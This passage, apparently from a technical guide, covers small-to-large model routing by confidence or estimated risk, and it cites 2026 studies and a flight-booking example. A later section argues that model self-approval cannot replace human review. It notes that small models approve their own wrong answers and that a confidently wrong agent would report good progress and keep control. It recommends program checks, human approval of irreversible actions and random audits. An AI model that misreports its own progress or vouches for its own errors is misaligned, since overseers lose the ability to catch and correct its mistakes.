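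The small model's confidence is a convenient signal for deciding which requests to pass to a larger model, but its value depends on the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. On reading comprehension and topic classification, passing on the least confident half of the answers gave accuracy 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than passing on a random half. On questions requiring knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was almost useless for finding the errors that the larger model could fix (an average AUROC of 0.51).

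Sending a quarter of the questions to the larger model cut running time by 28% to 58% compared with using the larger model alone. Sending half cut it by 1% to 32%. The questions were in four languages, and with a single confidence cut-off, the share sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota removed the gap with little effect on overall accuracy.

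An agent can also hand over single steps. In Younesi's *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters proposes each action, and a separate program estimates the risk that it is wrong. The estimate uses the model's word probabilities, whether the call has a valid form, whether repeated proposals agree, and how much harm the action could do. Risky steps go to a 7-billion-parameter model. These are the results for 100 tasks averaging about four steps:

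| Method | Tasks completed | Steps given to the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 0% |
| Whole tasks routed in advance | 57% | 30% |
| Random steps | 60% | 30% |
| Risky steps | 69% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 100% |

Sending randomly chosen steps to the larger model provides 12 of the 21 points gained, so more than half of the benefit comes from using the larger model at all. Choosing risky steps instead adds the other 9 points, but the 95% interval for that advantage runs from −0.6 to 18.8, so 100 tasks are too few to establish that it beats choosing at random. Routing also helps little when the small model is nearly as good as the large one. In a separate test of single steps, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% alone, and routing half of its steps raised this only to about 90%, no better than choosing the steps at random.

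### When self-approval replaces an outside check

A loop that ends with the model's approval may tempt an operator to drop human review. Suppose the booking model gets 80 of 100 bookings right, and staff who check every booking catch 90% of the errors, so two wrong bookings reach customers. The operator then adds a self-check that approves 95% of right bookings and 70% of wrong ones, and staff review only the bookings it rejects. The model approves 76 right bookings and 14 wrong ones. Accuracy among approved bookings is 84%, up from 80% before the self-check, but about 15 wrong bookings now reach customers instead of two, including any that staff miss.

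An approval rate of 70% for wrong answers is plausible. Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model approved every answer it gave, right or wrong. In the knowledge and reasoning test by Hossen and colleagues, the small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the answers in their top fifth by confidence.

The same weakness affects routing when the small model decides whether it needs help. In *AgentCollab* (2026), the larger model takes over when the small one reports that it has stopped making progress. A small model confidently booking the wrong flight would report good progress and keep control. *R2V Agent* (2026) bases the decision on a separate verifier's estimate of risk, so the operator can at least measure and adjust the verifier separately from the small model.

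Some outside checks need almost no compute. Before the agent pays for a flight, a short program can confirm that it is direct, includes a bag and costs no more than £150, and the program won't miss the same errors as the model. For conditions that a program can't check, the operator can require human approval of payments and other actions that are hard to undo. Younesi's system similarly requires more confidence before the small model may change or delete anything. In the single-step test, it carried out two risky wrong actions in 52, compared with eight for the small model alone, though Younesi does not present its risk levels as a safety guarantee.

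Staff should also review a random sample of the bookings the model approved, because reviewing only rejected bookings cannot reveal a wrong approval. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Zeng and colleagues likewise write that rehearsal does not remove the need for access controls, monitoring and human oversight.
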